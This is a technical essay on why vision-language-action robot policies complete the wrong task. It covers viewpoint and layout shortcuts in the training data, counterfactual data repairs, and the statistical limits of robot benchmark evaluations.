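The third test needs a large move, because the stress test has already shown that camera feedback can handle a move of 10 cm. It also works best with another object left in the usual area, so that an arm that goes there has something to pick up. The goal must be specific too, because a robot whose goal was to collect whatever stood in the usual place would also ignore the object being moved away.

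Another possible test is to change the instruction during a rollout. If the instruction changes from soup to butter when the gripper is halfway to the soup, the robot needs a path to the butter that no demonstration contains. A smooth redirection would suggest that the policy can combine a new target with its current position, while a return to the usual starting pose followed by the practiced butter reach would suggest that it is retrieving a trajectory from training.

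These tests are better at confirming goal pursuit than at ruling it out. A robot that fails to go around an obstacle may have the goal but lack the skill. A successful recovery may also be copied from training, since people sometimes fumble and retry while recording demonstrations. π0.5's earlier training covers many robots and homes, so a recovery that is absent from LIBERO may still be familiar. Testers would have to search the earlier data for it, as Physical Intelligence did when it searched π0.7's training data for the air fryer.

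Chen and colleagues made all their changes to scenes and instructions before the rollouts began, so their labels cannot show whether a failing policy was repeating a familiar trajectory or pursuing another goal. Some other experiments come closer to showing this. In the missing-bottle test by Zhou and colleagues, the gripper closed on empty air, which looks more like a practiced motion than an attempt to obtain the bottle, though the case is poorly documented. In the GRASP Lab kitchen, π0-FAST-DROID put the right object in a bowl and then went on to explore other objects, although a policy tracking the requested result would have had a reason to stop.

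The removal experiment by Fang and colleagues is more informative. When they removed the old target from the scene, the policies did significantly better on the newly requested task. A policy with a fixed wrong goal would not be expected to switch to the requested task just because its own had become impossible. The result makes more sense if the old target's presence helps trigger the old behavior. It is still compatible with a version of goal misgeneralization in which the cues in each scene determine the policy's goal.

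Improving the training data would not show which explanation is right, because much the same data would address both problems. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training environments can reduce goal misgeneralization by helping the agent distinguish the reward from things that merely accompany it. Chen and colleagues reduced familiar behavior by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. Such data would correct a wrong goal and would also prevent a policy from succeeding by choosing its actions from the instruction alone.

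## How training data tie actions to the wrong cues

If new demonstrations make a policy more likely to follow a changed task, the original demonstrations must have lacked something. Robot datasets often lack varied instructions for the same scene and varied object arrangements for the same instruction.

### Fitting the expert for the wrong reason

Policies trained by imitation relied on shortcuts before VLAs existed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the network to start braking. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, and one symptom is that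 extra information makes the policy worse. When they displayed the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, the policy predicted held-out expert moves more accurately but scored fewer points. Their remedy is to intervene, for example by switching the light on and seeing whether the expert brakes.

### Pooled datasets that barely overlap

For VLAs, the misleading cue often comes from how people assemble the data. Xing and colleagues examined a selection of 27 Open X-Embodiment datasets that several policies have trained on. Of the 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs share any task. Most datasets have fewer than ten tasks.

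The datasets' images are just as separate. When the team plotted image features from all the datasets together, each dataset formed its own clusters. The team also measured diversity by comparing the first images of randomly chosen episodes, counting a dataset as diverse if few pairs were nearly alike. Even DROID, whose collectors set out to increase variety, scored several orders of magnitude below ordinary image collections.

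The camera view and background can therefore reveal which dataset a scene comes from, and so which tasks are likely. In a simulated scene, Xing's team gave three policies trained on the pooled data the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from BridgeData V2. All three consistently picked up a cola can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 data.

The same thing can happen within one dataset. In recordings from a Berkeley laboratory, people changed the background as they went about their work, and those changes coincided with changes of task. In another dataset, the lighting also changed, but it did not predict the task.

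### How much a viewpoint reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues quantify this dependence. Let u be the task, which should determine the action, and v the viewpoint, which should not. Entropy H measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ n for n equally likely values. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces uncertainty about u.

Suppose two equally large datasets have no value of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each.

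1. The viewpoint reveals which dataset an episode comes from. It reveals nothing more about the task, because the two are independent within a dataset. One choice between two equal datasets is one bit, so I(u, v) = 1.
2. The uncertainty about u is that one bit plus the average uncertainty within the datasets: H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2. The same holds for v.
3. Dividing I(u, v) by the average of H(u) and H(v) gives a score between 0 and 1. With C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the score is

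2·I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C = 0 and the score is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. If each has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the score is 4/12, or 0.33.

In the second case, the viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the task, because it narrows eight tasks to four. The policy needs another cue to choose among those four. More variety within each dataset therefore leaves the shortcut in place but makes it insufficient to identify the task.

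A second formula gives an upper limit on the score for datasets that share some values. The limit falls to zero when the datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints, which is correct only if the shared values are equally common in both. For example, two datasets might both contain tasks 1 and 2 and cameras A and B. In the first, 90% of episodes show task 1 and 90%, chosen independently, use camera A. The second has the reverse proportions. When the two are pooled, 82% of the episodes from camera A show task 1, so the camera helps predict the task. The score is 0.32, although the formula limits it to zero. People who pool datasets need to balance the shared values as well as make the datasets overlap.

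Differences between datasets may explain why a policy relies on the viewpoint when the instruction predicts the action equally well. Xing's team points out that images from different datasets lie farther apart in feature space than instructions do. In a linear model, making the datasets ten times as far apart in one factor makes the first training step on that factor about ten times as large, so the model would learn the viewpoint first. Large networks need not behave like linear models, so this is only a plausible reason.

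### Breaking the link between view and task

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues split LIBERO-Spatial tasks into two sets, filmed each set from a different range of camera angles, and trained three policies on the results. They then tested the policies on the bowl positions from one set, seen from the camera angles of the other. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies always failed. As the team widened the ranges or brought them closer together, the policies first stopped going to the wrong position and only later began to complete the task.

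These scenes contained a single bowl, so a policy that went to the bowl in view would have passed without using the instruction. The failures therefore show that the viewpoint influenced the policy more than the bowl's visible position did. The team chose the camera ranges to capture the point where behavior changed, so the results show that the effect exists but not how large it is in ordinary datasets.

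More variety can make the problem worse. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the viewpoint alone identified the task, and MiniVLA's success rate in the exchanged conditions fell to zero.

In the two-camera experiment with π0, the robot had carried out the task associated with the camera, and the team then tried to correct this. The original data had 20 demonstrations per task, with a tissue bag and a snack bag always on the table. Human scorers gave each test rollout 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for mixed or unclear behavior, and 0 for an attempt at the right task.

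| Data used to fine-tune π0 | Average shortcut score | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own camera | 0.60 | 20 |
| The same, plus a third task filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75 |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55 |

Adding the third task helped because one view now appeared with two tasks, so the view alone no longer determined the action. The robot still never saw either original task from the other camera. The third task also added demonstrations, but the generated images helped without adding any new robot movements, so having more recorded movements can't be the whole explanation.

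The repair made π0 use the instruction, but the bags and the plate moved only slightly between demonstrations, so a policy that memorized one motion for each instruction could also have passed this test.

In another experiment, the team used software to swap the target objects between images from the two datasets. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The team did not focus on task success because its image editing was simplified.

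### The most that an instruction can add

A scene that always appears with the same task also limits what a policy can gain from reading the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* derives the limit from two ways of writing the same quantity. Let a be the action, ℓ the instruction and v the image. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).

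The last term cannot be negative, so I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). Given the image, the instruction can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. The best policy without language therefore has a training loss at most H(ℓ | v) higher than the best policy with language.

If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, the entropy of the instruction given the visual input, H(ℓ | v), is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If one instruction appears in 99% of the examples and another in the remaining 1%, it is 0.08 bits. With only one instruction it is zero, and the policy can fit the training data without using the instruction.

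*Seeing to Act* estimates this quantity by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for ten LIBERO instructions and 0.072 for the paper's own pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions.

The second figure is surprisingly low. Those scenes contain four objects, any of which can be the target, so the choice of object alone should leave 2 bits of uncertainty before the arm moves. One likely reason is that later frames show the arm on its way to the target. The classifier may also have memorized some training frames. An average over all frames can hide high uncertainty in the few frames where the instruction matters. If ten tasks share a scene and the arm's position reveals the task after the first 5% of frames, the average falls from 3.32 bits to 0.17.

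The arm's position then works rather like the brake light, since it results from the expert's earlier actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the closely related case of a policy that receives several past observations and copies the previous action. A VLA that starts toward the wrong object will soon receive an image that always went with that object in training. This could help explain why policies finish the wrong task so smoothly.

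Like the earlier argument about flow matching, the bound shows only what training permits. It also doesn't cover the opposite shortcut, in which the policy uses the instruction to look up an action.

The team's remedy is to train a motion generator without language, then add a separate part that matches motions to the instruction. On the team's pick-and-place benchmark, this policy succeeded in 84% of rollouts with familiar objects and 56% with new ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. Part of the lead comes from a separate pretrained grasping model that the policy also uses, but removing the two-step training lowered success substantially.

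### The same instruction with a different action

Chen and colleagues address the opposite shortcut with *equivariant counterfactual training*. They mirror the scene and the gripper's path from a demonstration, then replay the mirrored path in the simulator. If the robot succeeds, they keep the result as a new demonstration with the original instruction. The same instruction is then paired with reaches in different directions, so the policy has to look at the scene to choose between them.

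In the second part of the method, training puts each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update and adds their ordinary imitation losses. The team trained each version of π0.5 with the language model frozen and with the same number of steps and examples per update, then averaged the results of three training runs per version.

| LIBERO-PRO success, % | Swapped positions: original data | Swapped: mirrored data added | Swapped: added and paired | New tasks: original data | New tasks: mirrored data added | New tasks: added and paired |
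|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| Object | 38.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 23.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| Long | 12.7 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| Average | 36 | 56 | 59 | 21 | 30 | 28 |

Success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, and the new data account for 20 of those 23 points. The test layouts differed from the added ones. Even in the closest match, objects were an average of 6.4 cm from their places in the added layout. Success with swapped positions remained far below success on the unchanged tasks, which stayed at about 96%.

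Adding more of the original data did not have this effect. When the team increased the original demonstrations from 25% to 100%, success with swapped positions changed by less than five points on three suites and fell by 16 points on the Object suite. This agrees with the ★-Gen retest, where more robot data barely helped when the required action changed. Reinforcement learning on the familiar tasks also left the ordinary policy within four points of its starting score on every counterfactual test.

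#### A mirror image that the policy could not recognize

In the first attempt on the Object suite, the team mirrored each scene front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring changed the required reach but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image, so the policy had to learn different actions for scenes that looked nearly the same.

Mirroring left to right kept ordinary success at 93%, and adding a sideways or forward shift to the front-back mirror raised it to 97%. The added scenes must therefore look different enough to show which action is right, but this is not enough for success with swapped positions. In these early runs, which trained on Object alone, that success rate stayed below 8% in every version that preserved ordinary performance. It rose to 71% only in the later models, which used a different training recipe and all four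 suites.

#### Words that the new data did not teach

Retraining made the policy respond much more to a change in the named destination, but had little effect when the named object changed. When an instruction in the Spatial suite named a new destination, the original π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained policy did so in 3. When the instruction named a different object, both policies usually picked up the familiar black bowl, and the rate of completing the old task fell only from 73% to 70%.

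Chen and colleagues trace this to the training data. Across the suites, the same destination appears in different places, but every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl. Mirroring the scenes moves the bowl, but the policy still doesn't need to read the word "bowl". The original and retrained policies also differ in which parts of the network were trained, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement with destinations.

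#### Four hundred demonstrations on a real arm

The clearest comparison uses a real UR5e arm, a box and four objects: two cans, a candy and a cube. Every instruction is to put one of the objects in the box. The two training sets have 400 demonstrations each. One has 100 per object, all in a single layout, and the other has 25 per object in each of four layouts that mirror one another.

| Successful trials | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired training |
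|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unseen positions and a new can | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the last row, the team retrained the four-layout policies without the layout that matched the swapped one, so that none of the policies had seen that layout.

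The one-layout policy behaves much like a lookup table keyed by instruction. It picks the right object out of four in the familiar layout and handles reworded instructions, but it fails when the objects move. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations from 100 barely helped, raising successes at unseen positions from 1 to 3 out of 50 trials. Training on four layouts, with no extra demonstrations, helped far more. Pairing raised successes further, from 30 to 35 out of 40, but that gain could be chance.

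Pairing mattered more on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot operates drawers, switches and sliding doors. CALVIN's original data include demonstrations of the same instruction in scenes with differently placed fixtures. Pairing these demonstrations raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, with no new data. Each figure comes from one training run. Pairing also changes how often training uses each demonstration, so it isn't clear which part of the procedure helped.

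### New instructions for the same scene

A different method keeps the scene and changes the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with existing robot recordings and prompts a vision-language model for other actions the robot could have taken at certain moments. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the model might suggest turning left toward a door. It also outputs a simple command, such as "turn left". A small policy trained only on such commands produces a short movement, and *CAST* adds this movement and the new instruction to the training set.

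Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound. Let c be the simple command that describes an action. It is computed from the action, so it can't reveal more about the instruction than the action itself does:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ I(c; ℓ | v) = H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v).

The first term grows when one image goes with several commands, and the second is zero when each instruction implies a single command. With one instruction per image, this lower bound and the upper bound from *Seeing to Act* are both zero. With four equally likely instructions per image, each implying a different command, both bounds are 2 bits, so the instruction must add exactly 2 bits of information.

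The team tested a wheeled robot on 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five trials each. The new labels roughly doubled success, raising it 27 percentage points above that of a policy trained with descriptions of the original movements. For manipulation, the team generated 500,000 new instructions and movements from BridgeData V2. Success then doubled on six tasks with distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, as the bound predicts, because the scene then leaves only one sensible task.

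Human judges rated about 70% of the generated instructions and 60% of the generated descriptions of original movements as correct. Some of the new movements would probably have caused a collision. The method also adds a lot of data, and the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on as much extra data without new instructions.

### Which shortcut each dataset allows

The two methods rule out different shortcuts. When a scene appears with several instructions, a policy can no longer fit the demonstrations by choosing actions from the scene alone, and when an instruction appears with several layouts, the instruction alone is not enough either.

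| Training data | Instructions per scene | Directions to reach per instruction | Lookup that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | One | About one | Either |
| LIBERO-Spatial with mirrored scenes | One | Several | Scene-keyed |
| LIBERO-Goal | Ten | About one | Instruction-keyed |
| π0 with two cameras and a third task | Two per view | About one | Instruction-keyed |
| UR5e, one layout | Four | About one | Instruction-keyed |
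| UR5e, four layouts | Four | Several | Neither |

The second row helps explain why mirroring improved results much more with swapped positions than on new tasks. A mirrored Spatial scene still has only one task, so a policy can learn to find the bowl wherever it is without reading which object to pick up. Such a policy would pass many swap tests but fail when asked for something else. Success on new tasks rose most on Goal, where each scene has ten instructions, and not at all on Spatial. Object fits this explanation less well, because it also improved although each of its scenes has one task.

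These results support the view that missing distinctions in the data cause much of the failure. A shortage of demonstrations or an inability to perform the movements cannot explain the UR5e results, because the same starting model succeeded with the same number of demonstrations. The results also suggest that policies ignore language when trained on some datasets and bind instructions to actions when trained on others, so both explanations are right, but for different datasets.

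The repairs are weaker evidence about what the original networks computed, because a policy trained on four layouts has also practiced reaching in more directions, which alone could help it reach new places. To separate these effects, a tester could give each layout its own wording, so that the robot practices the same reaches while the words still predict every movement. If that policy failed with a familiar wording in a different layout, the extra reaching practice would not explain the repairs' success. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

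## How far test protocols distort the success rates

Chen and colleagues could trace failures to the training layouts because they held the starting model and the number of demonstrations fixed. Success rates from different teams rarely allow such a comparison, because the teams run different numbers of rollouts, judge them by different rules and choose checkpoints in different ways. Some of these choices change the success rate by more than the effect under study.

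| Test | Setting | What changed | New action required? | Rollouts per policy | Scorer | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, unfamiliar conditions | Real | Objects, surfaces, rooms | Partly | 1–5 per instruction | Person | No, the model is closed |
| OpenVLA, 17 sink tasks | Real | Appearance, positions, objects, target | Partly | 10 per task | Person | Roughly, at a rebuilt sink |
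| BridgeV2-★ | Real | One thing at a time | In 24 of 55 changes | 5 per condition | Person | Roughly, at a rebuilt sink |
| π0.5, new homes | Real | Rooms, objects, arrangement | Yes, within a familiar chore | 10 per chore | Person with a points list | No |
| Xing's two-camera test | Real | Camera view | No, but the view suggests another task | Apparently 20 | People | With a similar robot |
| Chen's UR5e test | Real | Object positions | Yes | 10–40 per condition | Person | With a similar robot |
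| LIBERO-Plus | Simulated | Seven kinds of change | Rarely | 1 per variant | Code | Yes |
| LIBERO-PRO | Simulated | Five kinds of change | In two of the five | 50 per task | Code | Yes, except the changed environments |
| LIBERO-CF | Simulated | The request | Yes | 50 per task | Code | Yes |
| INT-ACT | Simulated | Objects, wording, clutter | Partly | 72 per task | Code | Yes |
| Chen's labeled rollouts | Simulated | Instruction or layout | Usually | 3–60 per kind of change | One person, with a second checking 117 of 381 | Mostly |

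Most of the rollouts that require a new action come from simulation, where outsiders can rerun them. Tests on real robots avoid the simulator's errors, but most run ten or fewer rollouts per condition.

### What five rollouts can show

A 95% confidence interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Under the Wilson method, a true rate p belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For 3 successes in 5 trials, the condition is

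(0.6 − p)² ≤ 1.96² · p(1 − p)/5.

Multiplying out gives 1.768p² − 1.968p + 0.36 ≤ 0, which holds for p between about 0.23 and 0.88. A policy that usually fails could produce this result, and so could one that succeeds almost nine times in ten. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives the range of about 15% to 95% mentioned for the BridgeV2-★ trials.

| Rollouts, with 60% successful | Wilson interval for the true rate |
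|---|---|
| 5 | 23–88% |
| 10 | 31–83% |
| 50 | 46–72% |
| 500 | 56–64% |

These intervals assume independent rollouts, and simulated benchmarks often violate that assumption. For example, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of 500 rollouts on LIBERO-PRO's ten swapped Goal tasks, which gives an interval of roughly 34% to 42% for its success rate on those tasks. But all the successes came from four of the tasks, so as a sample of tasks the result is closer to 4 successes in 10. The interval for that is 17% to 69%, which is a better guide to how π0.5 would do on other tasks of the same kind.

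### Toyota's blind trials

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute applied a much stricter standard in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They compared policies trained from scratch on one task with policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They fine-tuned most of the pretrained policies on the same task before the comparison. Their models use a small language encoder instead of a full vision-language model, but the same procedure would work for any VLA.

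For each starting arrangement, an evaluator ran every policy in random order without knowing which policy was running. Between rollouts, the evaluator restored the scene by matching the live camera image to a stored one. Each real task had 50 rollouts per policy and condition, and each simulated task had about 200. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts. They disagreed with the original success score 2.3% of the time, so scoring errors were small compared with the uncertainty from 50 rollouts.

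The statistical tests also correct for the number of policies. Comparing k policies takes k(k − 1)/2 pairwise tests, which is three tests for three policies. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the tests, so with three tests a difference is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.017. Barreiros and colleagues did not correct for the number of tasks, so a few of their task-level differences could be due to chance.

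Barreiros and colleagues write on their project page that the confidence interval for 50 rollouts is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Even with 200 rollouts, their fine-tuned models were significantly better than the single-task policies on only 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks, and on 10 of 16 under changed lighting, colors, textures and camera settings. Pooling the tasks made the advantage clear in both conditions. In April 2026, the team released the outcome of every rollout behind its main comparisons in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models*, so outsiders can redo the statistics.

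Some differences reported for VLAs would meet this statistical standard. The p-values below come from an ordinary two-sided comparison of the published success rates.

| Comparison | Successes | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| UR5e, unseen positions: one training layout or four | 3/40 and 30/40 | Below 0.001 |
| The same, four layouts: without or with paired training | 30/40 and 35/40 | 0.15 |
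| Symbol tests: RT-1 or RT-2-PaLI-X | 8/50 and 41/50 | Below 0.001 |
| Hard unseen objects: RT-1 or RT-2-PaLI-X | 9/21 and 13/21 | 0.22 |
| BridgeV2-★ changes: OpenVLA or π0 | 93/275 and 122/275 | 0.011 |
| BridgeV2-★ changes: MiniVLA or π0 | 96/275 and 122/275 | 0.023 |
| π0.5 on CF-Spatial: old target present or removed | 183/750 and 408/750 | Below 0.001 |

The large effects of training layout and of removing the old target would still meet a corrected significance threshold, but many rankings of similar policies would not. Among the three policies in BridgeV2-★, π0's lead over OpenVLA meets the threshold, but its lead over MiniVLA does not. Even the result for OpenVLA is optimistic, because it treats all 275 trials as independent.

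A small p-value also can't replace blind scoring. A scorer who recognizes a policy can judge its borderline placements more leniently, even when trials alternate between policies, as they did in the π0.5 evaluation.

Toyota's intervals for success rates apply only to the particular checkpoints tested, and training the same model again could produce a better or worse one. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this variation because it would be very expensive.

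### Reporting the best checkpoint

Some teams reduce this variation in a way that favors their own model. Shi and colleagues trained MemoryVLA++ for 60,000 steps, ran LIBERO-Plus every 10,000 steps and reported the best result. The full benchmark has about 10,000 rollouts, so if the six checkpoints were equally good, luck would raise the best score by only about half a percentage point on average. But the checkpoints may actually differ in how well they handle a moved camera or a new starting pose, and choosing among them by test score then uses information that a generalization test is supposed to withhold.

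Luck matters much more on small benchmarks. For SimplerEnv, the same team trained for 50,000 steps, checked the model every 2,500 steps and reported the best checkpoint, with 24 rollouts on each of four tasks. At a true success rate of 70%, a score from 96 rollouts has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. If the team selected the checkpoint on the same rollouts it reported, it would therefore report about 79% on average. MemoryVLA++ leads π0 by 5.5 points, which is less than this 9-point bias. It leads CogACT, the main baseline, by 16.6 points, which is too much for selection alone to explain. But that comparison was still uneven, because CogACT's score came from only its official checkpoint.

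A team can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on separate tasks or by fixing the training length in advance. Barreiros and colleagues fine-tuned for 30,000 steps on each real task and 10,000 on each simulated one, although they set those numbers after noticing that performance peaked earlier on simulated tasks.

### One model name, several scores

Even "zero-shot" scores on LIBERO-Plus, from models that never trained on its altered demonstrations, can differ widely for the same named model. *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 65.0%, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it at 84.6%. With noisy images, the scores are 53.2% and 86.7%, respectively. The differences evidently come from testing different checkpoints or running them differently.

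The choice of baseline can decide whether a new model looks good. Shen and colleagues describe their model as competitive with π0.5 and give its score as 66.5% in the text and 65.8% in the table. Their model would trail the 84.6% version of π0.5 by about 18 points.

The original LIBERO benchmark has the same problem, because most papers train and test on the same four suites. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on 90 other LIBERO tasks, with no other robot data, and tested them on those four suites. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92% of rollouts on the 90 training tasks but only 5% on the four suites, where the usual version, fine-tuned on those suites, scores about 97%. Their method, which limits how far fine-tuning moves the vision layers from their pretrained weights, raised the number of successes on the four suites from 20 to 22 in 400 rollouts (5.0% to 5.5%),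 which could easily be chance. For a smaller model, the increase from 0 to 19 successes is convincing.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by including only models that use just the third-person camera, since a wrist camera helps with some visual changes, and by training them all on the original LIBERO data. The paper's model and a control version both succeed in about 82% of ordinary rollouts. Under visual changes, the paper's model succeeds in 69.1% and the control in 38.2%. Because the two do about equally well without visual changes, greater skill at the training tasks cannot explain the gap.

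### RoboArena's pairwise comparisons

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares policies without fixed tasks, using a network of evaluators at seven institutions who all work with the DROID robot platform. An evaluator can set up any scene and write any instruction, and receives two anonymous policies from a central server. The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, states a preference and explains it in writing.

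The simplest way to turn these preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If A's ability is one unit higher than B's, A should win about 73% of comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the observed preferences most probable.

This version treats every task alike, although two policies may both succeed at an easy task or both fail at a hard one. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden groups of tasks:

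P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)].

νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ is how much better or worse a policy does in that group than its overall ability suggests. Each term is the chance that A does well and B does not. Suppose A has ability 1, B has ability −1, and ψ = 0. On tasks of difficulty 0, A does well with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, so A alone does well 53% of the time. On very easy tasks, with difficulty −4, both nearly always do well, so A alone does well only 5% of the time. The fitting procedure infers the groups from the preferences alone, without data on the tasks.

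RoboArena ranked seven policies using 612 pairwise comparisons, or 1,224 rollouts. To check this ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each comparison, and the team ranked all seven by average progress across all 4,284 rollouts. RoboArena's ranking agreed with this reference better than a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did, and it was already accurate after about 100 comparisons.

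This check somewhat favors RoboArena because the reference ranking uses the same scenes and instructions as the pairwise comparisons, while the conventional evaluation uses different ones. The result shows that a modest number of varied comparisons can substitute for a much larger set of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that either ranking would hold in places such as hospitals or workshops.

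Letting evaluators choose their own tasks produces more variety than a single laboratory could easily arrange, and it makes the test hard to train for. But as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge, evaluators cannot isolate the effect of a camera angle or an object position when everything else changes too. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which also uses pairwise comparisons in its open track, points out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot.

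A preference between two policies is also too coarse to answer questions about goals. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently. They can also request the obvious task in each scene, and a policy could then win many comparisons without using the instruction.

### Grading how far a test departs from training

Two benchmarks from 2026 instead try to define more carefully how test conditions differ from training. The ICML paper *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* presents *LIBERO-Gen*, which tests in-distribution, compositional and domain generalization. Compositional generalization normally means handling familiar elements in combinations absent from training, such as a known object in a place where only other objects have stood. π0.5 was the best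 model, with 64.0% success on spatial combinations but only 21.2% on task combinations. On the corrected LIBERO-PRO tests, it averaged 27% across the suites with swapped positions and 26% on new tasks. Its scores on LIBERO-Gen and LIBERO-PRO are therefore roughly similar for new tasks but very different for new positions, so even one model has no single score for "spatial generalization".

*LIBERO-X*, a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented at the robotics conference RSS, has five levels. Each level keeps the earlier changes and adds a new kind. The team fine-tuned five VLAs on 2,520 new demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, then ran each test task ten times.

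| Level | What it adds | π0.5, % | Average of five models, % | Average as a share of the previous level, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly moved objects | 65.2 | 39.4 | |
| 2 | Larger movements | 53.2 | 29.6 | 75 |
| 3 | Swapped objects and extra clutter | 36.0 | 17.0 | 57 |
| 4 | New colors, textures, sizes and some unseen targets | 24.1 | 11.5 | 68 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 | 8.2 | 72 |

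The final change, rewording the instructions, removed 28% of the remaining successes, slightly more than the share removed by the larger movements at level 2. Wang and colleagues call the drop modest, but it was only about 3 points because few successes were left. The test also always adds changes in the same order, so its scores can't show how much rewording would matter in an otherwise familiar scene. LIBERO-Plus can show that, but it gives less information about the effect of many changes at once.

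Level 1 scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so the low score at that level needs a different explanation from the later drops. The policies may not have learned the tasks well, because the training set has only about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.9% at level 1 when trained on more than 20,000 LIBERO-Plus demonstrations and 29.0% when trained on the new data. Wang and colleagues conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data. However, the new data also contain the benchmark's own scenes and task types, which could explain much of the difference.

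### Errors that favor different policies

A test can make a policy look better at pursuing goals than it is, most importantly when the scene has only one plausible task. When Zhan and colleagues replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0.5 still averaged 46.9% success. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, each task in the Object suite has its own set of surrounding items, which reveals the target. The success rate with normal instructions on such a suite is hard to interpret without the score for a meaningless instruction to compare it with.

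Generous rules for counting an approach to an object as a success also inflate success rates. Web training can also make an "unseen" object familiar to the policy, as in the RT-2 tests, although recognizing such an object is still a real ability.

Other features of a test can make a policy fail even when it chooses the right goal. LIBERO-PRO's file-name error gave policies the wrong request, and some of its largest shifts put objects out of reach. In a badly replicated scene, a shifted camera can make the robot miss when it reaches. Control can also fail for reasons unrelated to the request. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts, so those rollouts don't show which object it would have chosen.

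Time limits can also turn a correct choice into a recorded failure. Barreiros and colleagues found that their policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation. When they cut off the real rollouts at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate was similarly low. Wang and colleagues set the limit in *LIBERO-X* at 1.1 times the average human completion time, partly to stop robots from succeeding by trial and error. Success rates keep rising until the limit is about 1.3 times that average. The shorter limit also penalizes a robot that drops the right object and goes back for it.

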